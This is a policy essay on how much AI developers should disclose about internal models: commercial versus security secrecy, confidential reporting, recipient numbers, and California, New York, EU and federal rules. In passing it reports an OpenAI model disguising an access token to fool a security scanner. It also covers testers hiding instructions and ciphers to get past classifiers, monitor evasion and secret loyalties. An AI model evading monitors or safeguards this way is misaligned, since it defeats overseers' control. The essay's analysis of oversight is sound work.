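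Commercial secrecy can be legitimate even when it doesn't protect the country. A company usually loses money when a generally useful method it invented spreads, but Brass-Gershovich and colleagues describe the effect on society as highly contested. More companies might use the method to make better products, but more people might also misuse it.

Commercial and national interests can conflict. Aschenbrenner imagines security measures that slow research by 10 percent. The country might be better off if every company adopted them, but a company that did so alone would fall behind its competitors. Developers therefore have a reason to spend too little on keeping out spies, even while they guard their secrets carefully from rivals and regulators. A company that invokes national security to withhold information should be able to show that it also spends money on other security measures.

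A company should also be able to say what a hostile state or criminal could do with the information. If they could use it to train a better model or get past a safeguard, the company has a security reason for secrecy. If only a competitor would benefit, the reason is commercial. Anthropic made a similar distinction when it explained the redactions in its Mythos risk report. If the information would only let critics complain, the company is trying to avoid embarrassment.

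The need for secrecy can change as models improve. In 2024, according to The Star, Anthropic's president, Daniela Amodei, said it would probably not be hugely harmful to society if someone else owned the company's latest technology. Less than two years later, Anthropic kept Mythos Preview off general sale because of its hacking capabilities.

### What the open-weight lag shows

Developers that release their models' weights are only months behind those that don't, which suggests that secrecy does not protect a lead of years. *Open models lag state-of-the-art closed models by 4 months*, published in May 2026 by Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, compared models with downloadable weights to closed models on Epoch AI's Capabilities Index. The index combines several measures of ability into one score. Since January 2026, the best open-weight models had trailed the best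 closed ones by an average of four months, or 8 points, about the difference between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. For example, the Chinese company Moonshot released its open-weight Kimi K2.6 in April 2026. It scored 151.6, slightly below the 153.5 of Gemini 3 Pro, which Google had released the previous November. Epoch AI had earlier put the average lag at three months.

This is hard to reconcile with Aschenbrenner's 2024 prediction that the gap would widen sharply because leading developers had stopped publishing their methods. He thought a few American companies would gain an advantage equivalent to having 10 or 100 times as much computing power. At RAND's rate, four months of progress is equivalent to having only about 1.4 times as much. The comparison is rough, since the lag reflects computing power and data as well as algorithms. But a developer with less computing power than the leaders can stay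 this close only if its methods are nearly as good as theirs, or better.

Aschenbrenner made an exception for companies that let their secrets leak, so a short lag is consistent with his argument if Chinese developers are stealing American methods. In that case, better security would lengthen the lead. But they might also be discovering the same methods themselves, so that secrecy gains only a few months. Or they might be training their models on the outputs of American ones, a technique called distillation. Secrecy about internal systems would do little to prevent that, because the outputs come from products already on sale. The Cipher Brief mentions claims that the Chinese company DeepSeek did this with ChatGPT, while Brass-Gershovich and colleagues credit DeepSeek's success at least partly to algorithmic innovations. The size of the lag is not enough to determine which explanation matters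 most.

The lag is also only an average, and the individual scores are quite uncertain. Epoch's range for Kimi K2.6, 148 to 159, is wider than the gap it is used to measure. The lag also varies by task. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* describes a test of reasoning about furniture assembly on which open-weight models trailed by about seven months.

Above all, the index mainly compares models that outsiders can use. A developer's best internal model may be months ahead of its best product, and competitors cannot distil a model without being able to query it. The lag behind internal systems could therefore be much longer than four months. Epoch's finding is good evidence that companies selling closed models do not have a lead of several years with those models, but it is much weaker evidence about the models they keep internal.

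Even a lead of a few months can be worth protecting, since it could give software firms an adaptation buffer in which to repair flaws. Aschenbrenner argues that when AI starts to improve itself quickly, a lead of a year or two would leave time for safety work, while a month or two would not. But a secret that rivals will discover anyway justifies less sacrifice than one that could stay hidden for decades. Another RAND report, *The Economics of AI Counterproliferation* (Sytsma, 2026), likewise concludes that export controls and similar tools can buy time but may not contain AI permanently.

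### The objection from computer security

Computer scientists were arguing about secrecy long before AI companies were. They use "security by obscurity" as a dismissive name for trying to protect a system by hiding how it works. The alternative dates to 1883, when Auguste Kerckhoffs argued that a military cipher should remain secure even if the enemy learns its design, so that only the key has to be secret.

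Hall, Mundahl and Park (2025), in *The Pitfalls of “Security by Obscurity”*, accept that hiding an AI system's design can slow down an attacker, who first has to work out how the system operates. The danger is that its owners come to rely on secrecy and leave flaws that outsiders would have found. For years, companies published supposedly anonymous data about their users. Organisations became more careful after researchers identified individuals in data from AOL and Netflix. Security researchers who discover a flaw now usually compromise by telling the company first and publishing after it has had time to make repairs.

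This argument works well for many AI safeguards. If an outside expert had noticed that splitting an access token in two would get it past OpenAI's scanner, OpenAI could have fixed the scanner and other developers could have checked theirs. The scanner's design was secret, but OpenAI's own model still found the flaw.

Some safeguards depend on secrecy. RAND's list of security measures includes planting false information to identify whoever leaks it, which stops working if the leaker knows which information is false. Hall and colleagues concede that people can game a performance measure more easily once they know what it is, and they see no good parallel to this problem in computer security. A developer might therefore publish a general description of its monitoring but keep the exact test questions and alert thresholds secret.

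The argument that openness improves security is much weaker for algorithmic insights. When someone finds a fault in a safeguard, its owner can repair it. Publishing an insight might help others find mistakes in it, but it would also give every reader the full benefit, and the developer could not take that back. Kerckhoffs's principle does not require anyone to publish the key, and it gives no reason to publish model weights either. Sharing a method doesn't make it more secure, though there may be good scientific reasons to share it.

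Scrutiny also works best when many people can examine a system. Hardly anyone outside a developer can test its internal models, so describing the safeguards to a few officials would bring only part of the benefit that Hall and colleagues have in mind.

### Secrecy as a pretext

Strict security can give a small group the exclusive access that Forethought fears. Aschenbrenner wants researchers to work in rooms built for handling classified information, with constant monitoring and much less freedom to leave. Only a small group would know the key details of a breakthrough, and the government could threaten leakers with prison. At RAND's highest security level, staff might live on site and face travel restrictions.

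A leader who planned to use a secret model to seize power would want many of the same measures, because few employees would know what the model could do and those who did would find it hard to warn anyone. The leader could justify the measures by pointing to the real threat of foreign spies stealing AI secrets. Even if an honest leader introduced them to stop spies, a less honest successor would inherit the same powers.

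Secrecy could also keep overseers uninformed without stopping spies. Aschenbrenner quotes the investor Marc Andreessen, who assumes China downloads all American AI research every night. Andreessen offers no proof, but if he is even partly right, a company that hides its methods from the US Congress is not hiding them from Beijing. The Cipher Brief warns that Chinese hackers might come to know more about American internal models than US national security leaders do. It recommends that the government learn about these models, including those that companies never intend to release. Acharya and Delaney, who also favour more government visibility, think the industry's current security is probably too weak to stop sophisticated attackers. So for people who worry about theft, telling the government about internal models can be part of good security.

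One way to recognise a pretext is to check whether the security rules apply to the company's leaders. At RAND's fourth security level, access to the most sensitive insights requires at least two people, and no single insider should be able to obtain all of them. Aschenbrenner wants several people to approve any code before it runs. If these rules applied to the chief executive, they would make a secret project harder to run. Exempting an executive would weaken the company's security, since Brass-Gershovich and colleagues count senior insiders among the possible thieves. They also list whistleblower protection among their basic security measures, so a tightly guarded company can still give staff a way to report wrongdoing.

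The case for secrecy also depends on what the leader wants to hide. The risk of theft is a strong reason to withhold weights, valuable methods and the exact workings of some safeguards, but a much weaker reason to hide who may give a model instructions, what kind of work it does, or whether anyone can use it without monitoring. These facts may occasionally hint at a method, but a rival could not learn from them how to train a better model, and they are the most likely to expose an attempt to misuse a model.

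## The case for telling a few trusted bodies in confidence

Developers could publish a general account of their internal models and give the sensitive details in confidence to a few outsiders, such as a regulator, an evaluator and some legislators. Forethought and Charnock et al. both propose versions of this. It is a good compromise only if most of what overseers need to know would be of little use to a thief, and if a few recipients who are independent of each other provide most of the protection that full publication would.

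### What overseers need and what thieves want

For each of their four categories (capabilities, usage, safety mitigations and governance), Charnock and colleagues ask what a disclosure would show, what it would risk and how a developer could reduce the risk. They mainly suggest delaying publication, reporting proportions instead of details, redacting, and putting the details in a confidential annex.

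Test scores show how quickly a developer's internal models are improving. Charnock and colleagues suggest using a few public tests of AI research and software engineering, such as RE-Bench and SWE-Bench Pro. Outsiders who know which public model an internal one is related to can also infer what safety training it probably had. A sudden shift of computing power toward internal models may mean that AI is taking over more of the research.

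Competitors could use some of this information too. They might learn of a new training run long before the release, or react to a jump in internal computing power by speeding up their own research. The proposed remedy for the first problem is to tell regulators and auditors about the model's family at once and the public a little later. The news loses its value to rivals once the model is out, but a regulator needs it early. For computing power, a developer could publish a rough proportion, or give the figure only to recipients who have signed a nondisclosure agreement. As for the test scores, Charnock and colleagues admit that the best models may be close to the top of these tests, so the scores will reveal less over time.

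Overseers can better judge how bad an accident could be if they know how a model is used. A model that generates training data for its successor can do more lasting damage than one that only answers questions from staff. But a detailed description of how the model is used might give competitors new ideas. The developer could therefore tell the public that the model generates training data, and tell only trusted bodies which data it generates and how much freedom it has.

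Developers might also fear that a regulator will dislike what it reads. Charnock and colleagues concede that confidentiality cannot remove this risk, but the risk hardly counts against disclosure, because regulators receive such reports partly so that they can object.

Charnock and colleagues argue that who should see information about a safety mitigation depends on whether it is a safeguard or a training method, which they call an alignment practice. Training a model to follow a written constitution is an alignment practice, and developers can usually describe it in public. A program that scans the model's actions for signs of theft is a safeguard, and its details should go to trusted bodies through encrypted channels of the kind auditors already use.

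This distinction addresses security but not commercial value. Reinforcement learning from human feedback is an alignment practice, but RAND also cites it as a method that would have been well worth stealing before it was published. A developer could reasonably tell the public what its alignment training is for and how well the model behaves afterwards, without revealing how the training is done.

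Sharing the details of safeguards with experts is worth the risk. According to Charnock and colleagues, David Rein of METR spent three weeks attacking part of Anthropic's internal monitoring and security systems and found several new vulnerabilities. He could not have done this with only a public summary.

Governance covers which uses the developer prohibits, who has access to the models, how staff can report problems and how often the company reviews its rules. Little of this is technical, so disclosing it mostly risks harming the company's reputation. Less obviously, a company that must publish whatever it finds may decide not to look very hard, and a company may point to a competitor's weaker rules as a reason not to improve its own. Charnock and colleagues suggest that outside reviewers keep their reviews confidential so that developers will be more open with them. This confidentiality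 protects companies only from embarrassment, but it may still be worth accepting if the reviewer learns much more and can act on it.

### Where to begin

Charnock and colleagues pick out four disclosures that they think offer a lot of benefit for little cost or risk:

1. which worrying behaviours the developer monitors, and how it plans to respond to them
2. in broad terms, how the capabilities of internal models differ from those of public ones
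3. what safety mitigations apply to internal models
4. what proportion of changes to the training process a human expert reviews, and how

Version 3.0 of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy already commits the company to covering internal models in its risk reports if they may pose risks beyond those of its public models. The proportion of changes that humans review reveals almost nothing about the changes themselves. Overseers would learn more from the number of faults the reviewers found, but Charnock and colleagues think that figure may belong in a private report because it could expose gaps in oversight.

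All four items are mainly about accidents, and none covers who can use the models or change their instructions. Charnock and colleagues include access in their longer list, under governance, but someone worried about a coup would put it first. Reporting it would also take little effort, because a company that restricts access to a model must already know roughly how many people have access.

One proposal is for a new report whenever internal use changes significantly, and at least every 90 days. But the developer will normally decide which changes are significant.

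### An invented report, sorted

The developer Larkspur, its internal model L7, and everything else in the table are invented, but the table follows Charnock and colleagues where they give a general rule. "Confidential" means named outsiders receive the line but may not publish it. "Withheld" means the line goes into no report, though an evaluator might still visit Larkspur's premises to inspect what it describes.

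| Line of the report | Treatment | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Larkspur has used L7 internally since March 3. | Public after a short delay | Rivals learn that the model exists but not how to build it. |
| L7 is much better than Larkspur's products at finding software flaws. | Public | Defenders need the warning. Exact scores can stay confidential. |
| L7 takes 61% of the computing power Larkspur uses to run models internally, up from 35% last quarter. | Confidential | The jump could push rivals to speed up. |
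| L7 writes code, tests other models and generates training data. | Public | Rivals would expect this. |
| L7 generates the data for the third stage of training. | Confidential | Overseers can see where an error might spread, but rivals would learn part of the method. |
| The filter that selects this data works as follows. | Withheld | A rival could copy it. |
| A human expert reviews 40% of changes to the training code. | Public | The number reveals no method. |
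| A monitor checks every action before it runs. | Public | An attacker would assume so anyway. |
| In tests, the monitor missed 7 of 50 staged attacks, all using the same trick. | Confidential | An evaluator can check the repair, but an attacker could use the trick. |
| The monitor's code and alert thresholds are as follows. | Withheld | An evaluator can test the monitor without taking a copy away. |
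| 900 employees can use L7, and 12 can change its standing instructions. | Public | The 12 names stay confidential, because spies might target those people. |
| Nobody has logged the chief executive's use of L7 since May. | Confidential until fixed, then public | Overseers need to know at once, but a thief would love an account that nobody logs. |

The last line is the hardest to place because it is the strongest sign of possible misuse in the report, yet Larkspur could truthfully say that publishing it would create a security risk. That risk justifies keeping it from the public for a few days, until the company turns the logging back on, but not from overseers, who need to find out why the logging stopped. At least one overseer should be someone the chief executive cannot dismiss.

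Much also depends on who decides what to publish and what to report privately. Charnock and colleagues would leave that to developers until the risks are clearer. Larkspur's managers would then choose how to treat the line about their own boss, and they might well withhold it.

### What developers already publish

Developers have recently published more about internal use than the table might suggest. In September 2026 Anthropic released a prototype "R&D Automation Index", which measures how much of the company's own AI research and development its Claude models do. It uses a scale by Epoch AI that runs from AL0, where AI plays no part, to AL5, where AI works without a human. At AL4 the AI "leads", meaning it can complete most of a task from a general instruction while a human supervises. Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* reports that Claude led 26% of this work in August, up from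 less than 1% in February. Claude had not reached AL5 in any area Anthropic measured.

Anthropic also published figures on its monitoring. About 30,000 AI agents were working at any one time on its most-used internal platform. An automatic monitor checked every action before the agent carried it out. In August, it analysed more than one billion decisions and blocked about one in 47,000, or over 21,000 in total. A second system looked for problems afterwards, flagging roughly 100,000 transcripts a week for further automated review and passing about 50 to humans. Safety work took about 6% of the computing power for AI research in a sample week in July.

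These numbers are useful, and they contain no instructions a competitor could follow. But nobody outside the company can tell from them whether the 21,000 blocked decisions were dangerous or trivial, or how many bad ones the monitor let through. Anthropic also calculated the 26% from its internal records and used its own models to do the rating. An evaluator with confidential access could use the public figures to decide what to ask about, reclassify a sample of the work, and look at some of the blocked decisions.

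Anthropic explained the release by saying the public "needs more information" while the world considers slowing AI development, Ghaffary reports in *Anthropic says Claude drives over 25% of its research and development*.

OpenAI went further in one respect in November, when its chief scientist published how well the company's models do at pretraining, the first stage of training, in which a model learns to predict the next token (a word or part of a word) in a huge body of text. The measure, log-perplexity, is the average of −log *p* over a test text, where *p* is the probability the model gave to each token that actually came next, so lower scores are better. OpenAI tested its models on a sample of its own code that it had kept out of training. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI reveals internal pretraining metrics, wants an AI speed limit* gives scores of about 0.99 for GPT-3.5 and 0.91 for GPT-4.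 At about 0.76, a more recent model began to solve long-unsolved mathematical problems. If OpenAI used natural logarithms, as is usual, the typical probability that a model gave to the right token rose from about 37% at 0.99 to 47% at 0.76 (*e*^−0.99 ≈ 0.37 and *e*^−0.76 ≈ 0.47).

Developers usually guard such figures closely as trade secrets, according to Hindustan Times. In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, Pachocki (2026) admits that they give competitors "a clearer picture of where we stand", but he thought the need for shared safety measures was more urgent. According to The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Calls For Common AI Safety Limits*, he wants developers to agree on limits, based partly on this score, that they would not cross until they could monitor their models better.

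Microsoft then published a score of 0.819 for its MAI-2 Base model. This score is directly comparable with OpenAI's because OpenAI let Microsoft use the same test, and both companies divide text into tokens in the same way. The comparison would be harder for most other developers.

The score also misses progress made in later stages of training. The blogger thezvi points out in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* that GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 have similar scores, though they were released almost three years apart, because most of OpenAI's progress in between came from those stages. A regulator who looked only at perplexity would have concluded that OpenAI had made very little progress.

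Both companies published their results but not their methods. Even so, a rival that learns what OpenAI's models could do at 0.76 has a new target and may decide to spend more to reach it. OpenAI judged that risk on its own and accepted it.

### When evidence of risk is also a trade secret

Overseers sometimes need the same information that a rival would like to steal. In METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), the evaluators tried to work out how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. Anthropic gave them internal data and let them interview staff. In return, it could redact any non-public information from what they published.

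They were able to publish their main conclusions. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports the finding that Anthropic's models had improved about 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. The report also revealed three unreleased models and roughly when the company finished training them. But Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. The company said it wanted to remove confidential information that could help other developers go faster.

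Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, defended the decision in a post that appears in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). He wrote that explaining exactly what was driving the speed-up would reveal commercially sensitive information and risk "handing out a roadmap for others to go faster", but accepted that the redactions made the work harder for others to check.

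His argument is plausible. Anyone who wants to know whether AI research will keep accelerating has to know what is causing the acceleration and what might slow it down, and a competitor who wants to accelerate needs the same information. Thezvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* reports that the redacted material included the analysis of possible bottlenecks. An overseer would use that analysis to estimate how much time is left, but a rival could use it to choose which problems to solve. Cutting the sensitive sentences would not help, because they contain the evidence.

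So overseers mostly need different information from thieves when they ask who may instruct a model, what the model may do without permission and whether anyone monitors it. But they need much of the same information to judge how fast AI research will go, and some of the same information to judge whether a safeguard works. These last two questions are important, and a developer could leave them open while answering everything else on an overseer's list.

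Still, the overlap does more to support confidential disclosure than to undermine it. If the evidence were harmless, Anthropic could have published it, and if no outsider had seen it, the public would have had only Anthropic's word. Anthropic used the same arrangement for its August risk report, giving evaluators a private version and everyone else a redacted one. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the catastrophic risks from the company's models of mid-July were low, but said the models might already have crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. Confidential access had not made METR repeat the company's view. thezvi reports that OpenAI agreed in November to let four outside assessors examine selected aspects of its models and safeguards, also with limits on what they may publish.

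One evaluator may not be enough, though. METR says that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, and that both its researchers and Anthropic's were very uncertain. A second evaluator with different assumptions might reach a different conclusion from the same evidence. The public cannot give that second opinion because it has not seen the redacted material.

A developer may also exaggerate the overlap. Nathan Calvin, whom thezvi quotes, suspects that the full assessment contains Anthropic's perplexity scores, though he says he has no inside information. He argues that such numbers cannot be very commercially sensitive, since OpenAI released its own. That goes too far, because OpenAI itself saw a downside to the release, and the downside might be greater for a company in a different position. But a score shows how good a model is without revealing how it was built,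 so McCandlish's point about a roadmap applies much less to it. Now that OpenAI and Microsoft have published their scores, a developer that refuses should at least explain why.

Anthropic might have withheld the numbers for legal reasons unrelated to rivals or spies. thezvi notes that the company had recently sold shares to the public and was in a "quiet period" until December 14, during which releasing new figures could have exposed it to lawsuits from investors. That could be a good reason to delay publication, but it seems a much weaker reason to keep the numbers from an overseer who has promised not to pass them on.

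### How many recipients are enough

A Forethought chart compares the risks of a coup and of proliferation, depending on who can use a dangerous AI capability. The risk of a coup is very high when a single actor has access, and Forethought strongly recommends against this. Giving nobody access works only if nobody can get around the guardrails, because anyone who did would become the single actor with access. Giving everyone access would end the monopoly, but it would also give the capability to terrorists and hostile states. For dangerous capabilities, Forethought therefore wants several trusted parties to have access and to monitor each other's use.

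The number of parties that should have access depends on the capability. Forethought would not share military capabilities widely, but wants more than one government body to oversee them. It would give employees and auditors access to a model's AI research capabilities, so that nobody can give a model a secret loyalty too sophisticated for the others to detect. It thinks most capabilities could be made available to the public with negligible risk.

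The chart is about the ability to use a capability, not knowledge of it. A legislator who knows that a company's model can design weapons still cannot design one, so information is usually safer to share than access, and more people can have it. Information also protects less, because it does not let outsiders match what the company can do. The danger of relying on one party, shown in the chart, applies to information too, because if only one outsider knows about a hidden system, a plotter needs to win over only that person.

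A simple calculation shows why a few recipients might be enough. Suppose, for illustration, each recipient has a 1% chance of leaking the information and, if there is misconduct, a 20% chance of exposing it. "Exposing" here means bringing it to someone who can stop it, such as a court or a board, and doesn't require publishing it. If recipients act independently, the chance that at least one of *n* recipients leaks is 1 − 0.99^*n*, and the chance that at least one exposes the misconduct is 1 − 0.8^*n*.

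| Recipients | Chance of a leak | Chance that someone exposes misconduct |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1% | 20% |
| 5 | 4.9% | 67% |
| 20 | 18% | 99% |
| 200 | 87% | nearly 100% |

Going from 5 recipients to 20 adds 13 percentage points to the chance of a leak and 32 to the chance of exposure. Going from 20 to 200 adds 68 points to the chance of a leak but only about one to the chance of exposure, because exposure is already almost certain with 20.

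The best number of recipients depends on how harmful a leak would be and how likely misconduct is. If misconduct is certain and a leak would do as much harm as failing to expose it, the developer should stop at 15, because a sixteenth recipient would add more risk than protection. If the chance of misconduct is only one in ten, the best number falls to four, since a leak can happen whether or not anyone has done anything wrong. It also falls to four if misconduct is certain but a leak would be ten times as harmful. This suggests giving different parts of a report to different numbers of people. Twenty could know how many employees can change a model's instructions, while only three or four see the evidence on what is speeding up research.

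In practice, recipients are often organisations with several staff who would read the report. If five bodies each let ten people read it, and each person has a 1% chance of leaking it, the chance of a leak is nearly 40%, compared with 4.9% if only one person at each body reads it. The chance that a problem is exposed may not rise with it, because junior staff might have no authority to act on what they read. A confidentiality agreement that forbids recipients to take a problem to anyone reduces the 20% to zero, however many recipients there are.

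The calculation fails most badly when recipients are not independent. Suppose that a president appoints all 20 and that they all do what the president wants. They then act as one recipient in exposing misconduct, so the chance of exposure stays at 20%. But each of them can still lose a document or talk to a spy, so the chance of a leak is still 18%. Even if there is only a 50% chance that the president has chosen only people who will keep quiet, and the recipients are otherwise independent, the chance of exposure is just 49%. Five recipients whom nobody controls would have a 67% chance of exposing misconduct, with about a quarter of the leak risk.

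Recipients can share the same weaknesses even when they report to different people. Twenty legislators who read the same redacted report will all miss whatever the developer removed. Evaluators who need a developer's permission to return next year may all hesitate to criticise it, and each recipient may assume that another will speak up. If all the recipients keep their copies in one database, a single break-in exposes everything, though one well-guarded database might still be safer than 20 ordinary offices.

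Forethought demands that the recipients include people from every major party. The need for independence supports this, because one opposition legislator could add more protection than ten more officials who answer to the president.

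## Reporting to governments and cleared officials

So far, the law requires reports about internal models to go mainly to executive agencies, and it gives those agencies few ways to check the reports. California and the European Union already have rules that cover internal use. New York's take effect on January 1, 2027, and Illinois will require audits from 2028. Congress has not passed a comparable law.

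### What the laws require

| Law | Who receives the reports | Regular reports on internal use | Deadline after an incident | Independent check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California, SB 53 | Office of Emergency Services | Summary of risk assessments every three months | 15 days, or 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger | None |
| New York, RAISE Act | An office in the Department of Financial Services | Summary of risk assessments every three months | 72 hours, or 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger | None |
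| EU Code of Practice | AI Office of the European Commission | Safety framework, plus a detailed report once a model is on the market | 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm | The AI Office may evaluate a model itself |

SB 53's main duties apply to companies that have trained a model with more than 10^26 computing operations and have annual revenue above $500 million. Such a company must assess whether its internal use of a model could contribute to a catastrophe, meaning more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, from a single incident. By default, it sends a summary to California's Office of Emergency Services every three months. The National Law Review's *California Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act Establishes New Compliance Frameworks* (2026) notes that a company can specify another reasonable schedule in writing.

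The public cannot obtain these summaries, because SB 53 exempts them from California's public-records law. Companies publish a separate safety framework, from which they may redact trade secrets and anything that would endanger public safety, national security or their own cybersecurity. They must describe what kind of material they removed and why, as far as they can without revealing it, and keep the full text for five years. An investigator could later compare the two versions, but nobody has to do so when the framework is published. The redaction rule covers published documents. A company has little need for such a rule in its summaries to the state, because it already chooses what to include in them.

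California's incident deadlines apply only to critical safety incidents, which the law defines narrowly. Theft of model weights or loss of control over a model counts only if it leads to death or injury. A model that deceives its developer to get past monitoring can count even if it hurts nobody, but only if it does so outside a test designed to provoke the behaviour and the deception shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe. The developer is the first to judge whether an incident meets these conditions. The OpenAI model that disguised an access token to fool a security scanner might not qualify, because it told the user what it was doing.

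New York copied most of California's provisions. It also requires large developers to register with the state and renew the registration every two years, which Kwon and Casper think partly solves the problem of a regulator not knowing which companies to question. The register lists the developers but not the models they run internally. The act covers only models that a company develops, deploys or operates at least partly in New York.

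Europe's rules are less clear. The EU's AI Act covers systems that a company puts into service "for own use". Under Recital 97, part of the act's explanatory preamble, a general-purpose model counts as being on the market once its developer builds it into such a system. Kwon and Casper conclude that the act would cover most internal models in operational use, though nobody has tested this. They also say that regulators would get only a general safety framework for these models, because the Code of Practice calls for a detailed Model Report only when a developer places a model on the market. These conclusions seem to conflict, because if the recital puts an internal model on the market for legal purposes, the developer would arguably have to submit the detailed report too.

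That report would be useful. As Charnock and colleagues point out, under the Code it should describe how the developer has used the model to build, oversee or evaluate other models. But the Code is voluntary, and Meta declined to sign it. The act binds every company it covers, and it lets the AI Office demand access to a model, including its source code, or appoint experts to evaluate it. Of the powers in the table, this comes closest to verification, but an official still needs a reason to use it on a model the company has never released.

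Illinois's SB 315 will at least bring in auditors, which neither California nor New York does.

### Terms that developers define for themselves

Both American laws in the table require a company to review its risk assessments before it decides to release a model or to "use it extensively internally". Neither defines "extensively", so a company could run a model for weeks and call it testing. Kwon and Casper note that the word could refer to how long staff use a model, how much they use it or how far they rely on its output.

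Companies also decide which changes to a model require new reporting. Under the EU Code, signatories must update a Model Report after a change, such as giving the model new tools, only if they have reasonable grounds to believe that the change has materially undermined their earlier argument for the model's safety. California and New York ask each company to write its own criteria for when a modified model requires new disclosures. In both states, a company must publish a report on a model when it makes the model available to a third party, so a model that stays internal may never need one.

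Penalties compensate for some of this. SB 53 forbids materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk and penalizes large developers for breaking their own published frameworks. JD Supra's *California Continues to Lead on AI with New Legislation and Enforcement Steps* puts the maximum penalty at $1 million per violation, which is at most 0.2% of annual revenue for any company large enough to face the law's main duties. A penalty also requires someone to notice the violation. In February, Fortune (2026) reported a watchdog group's claim that OpenAI had broken its safety commitments, and therefore SB 53, when it released the coding model GPT-5.3-Codex. OpenAI said it was confident it had complied. An outside group would find it much harder to make such an accusation about a model used only inside the company.

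Maheshwari and colleagues, at the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), have designed a single risk report that would meet the requirements of California, New York and the EU. To keep the work manageable, a developer would generally report only on its most capable or riskiest internal model. The report would give specific indicators, rather than general assurances, for each way harm could occur. Indicators of danger from the company's own staff would go mainly to regulators in confidence.

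A common format would let officials compare companies, and one report takes less work to write than three. But the format would not show whether the indicators are accurate. The confidential part matters most to anyone worried about a coup, because it concerns insiders who might misuse a model. Only a handful of executive agencies would receive that part, unless they chose to pass it on.

### The federal bill

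A federal law could replace the state rules. In July 2026 Representative Jay Obernolte, a Republican, introduced the FRONTIER Act with Lori Trahan, a Democrat, and others. According to *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026), the bill would make developers of the most capable models publish information about those models, plan for severe risks, report safety incidents and submit to review by independent verification organisations. The independent review would fill the largest gap in the California and New York laws. But the bill would bar states from adding their own duties on risk transparency, audits and incident reporting.

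The FRONTIER Act has moved slowly. Kelley (2026) reported in *Dem lawmaker hopes to add AI containment language to FRONTIER Act* that in August Representative Suhas Subramanyam wanted a committee vote in September and new language on keeping models contained. Obernolte then hoped for a hearing in November and a full House vote in December. As of December 2, states were still acting without comprehensive federal legislation, according to Keith (2026) in *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation*.

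By then Democrats had won both chambers, and Trahan was rewriting the bill. She may go ahead without Obernolte, who has not agreed to her changes, according to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026). Her version would expand incident reporting and add disclosure and audit requirements for AI systems that help build new models with little human involvement, which is largely an internal use. Stricter state laws would survive, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026), though Trahan had released only an outline. If Congress does not pass the bill before the new members take their seats in January, sponsors will have to reintroduce it.

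The rewritten bill could still miss internal models if its penalties depend on release. Kwon and Casper found this flaw in the 2025 federal bill that would let the Department of Energy request model weights. That bill would bar a company that did not cooperate from releasing its model, which would not deter a company that had no plans to release it.

### Government testers

Voluntary testing lets governments examine the model itself, which written reports do not. The main testers are the UK's AI Security Institute and the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the US Department of Commerce. Charnock and colleagues report that Anthropic and OpenAI gave both institutes non-public versions of their classifiers, the programs that detect harmful requests and answers. The testers found ways to hide instructions in material the model reads, to disguise a harmful request with a cipher,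 and to get past the safeguards on almost any subject. The companies used these findings to strengthen their protections.

This is good evidence that officials can handle sensitive details usefully. But it concerns safeguards, so it is only weak evidence on whether officials could detect a secret loyalty or find out who inside a company can change a model's instructions. Developers also choose what to submit, so the institutes can test an internal model only if the company tells them it exists and gives them access.

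FedScoop's *Bipartisan ‘Great American AI Act’ draft proposes new federal AI governance framework* reported in June that Congress had never formally authorised the American institute, CAISI, which the executive branch had created and then renamed. The draft bill it described would authorise the institute and funding of $100 million a year for three years. Without such a law, a president who disliked the institute's findings could redirect or close it.

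Buchanan's *AI Legislative Status* describes Executive Order 14409, which President Trump signed on June 2, as a voluntary vetting regime for advanced models. The government previews new models under this order. Officials may learn a great deal from the previews, but the information stays with people who answer to the president, and he decides what to do with it.

### Legislators who can keep a secret

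Forethought wants legislators from every major party to receive information too sensitive to publish. The nearest American precedent is congressional oversight of the intelligence agencies.

The Senate set up a permanent intelligence committee in 1976 and the House followed in 1977, after investigations found that the CIA, the FBI and other agencies had spied on Americans and that the CIA had plotted to kill foreign leaders. The law requires the executive to keep both committees "fully and currently informed". Together they have about 40 members, who read classified documents in secure rooms and have staff with security clearances. The members themselves need no clearance, because their elected office gives them access.

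In extraordinary circumstances, the president can further restrict information about covert operations to the "Gang of Eight": the party leaders in each chamber, and the chair and senior minority member of each intelligence committee. Normally four of the eight come from each party. Since 2010 the president has had to give written reasons for the restriction and give the other committee members at least a general description.

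Members who dislike what they hear can question officials, write objections and try to cut the agency's funds, but they normally cannot tell the public or most of their colleagues what they have learned. Each chamber has a procedure for publishing classified information, even against the president's wishes if the full chamber agrees, but the committees have been very reluctant to use it. The House committee first used its procedure in 2018, when its Republican majority released a memo criticising the FBI's surveillance of a former Trump campaign adviser, and President Trump did not object.

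The system has failed in several ways. In January 1986 President Reagan approved arms sales to Iran and ordered the CIA not to tell Congress, which found out in November after a Lebanese magazine reported the sales. After the September 11 attacks in 2001, the Bush administration told only a few members of Congress about its warrantless surveillance of communications. One of them, Senator Jay Rockefeller, wrote to Vice President Cheney in 2003 that he could not evaluate the programme because he was not allowed to consult staff or lawyers. He kept a sealed copy of the letter as proof that he had objected. The programme continued, and the public learned of it from the New York Times more than two years later.

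In 2014 the Senate committee concluded that the CIA had given Congress inaccurate information about its harsh interrogation of prisoners. The CIA had first briefed the committee's leaders after the interrogations began. It briefed the full committee four years later, hours before President Bush announced the programme.

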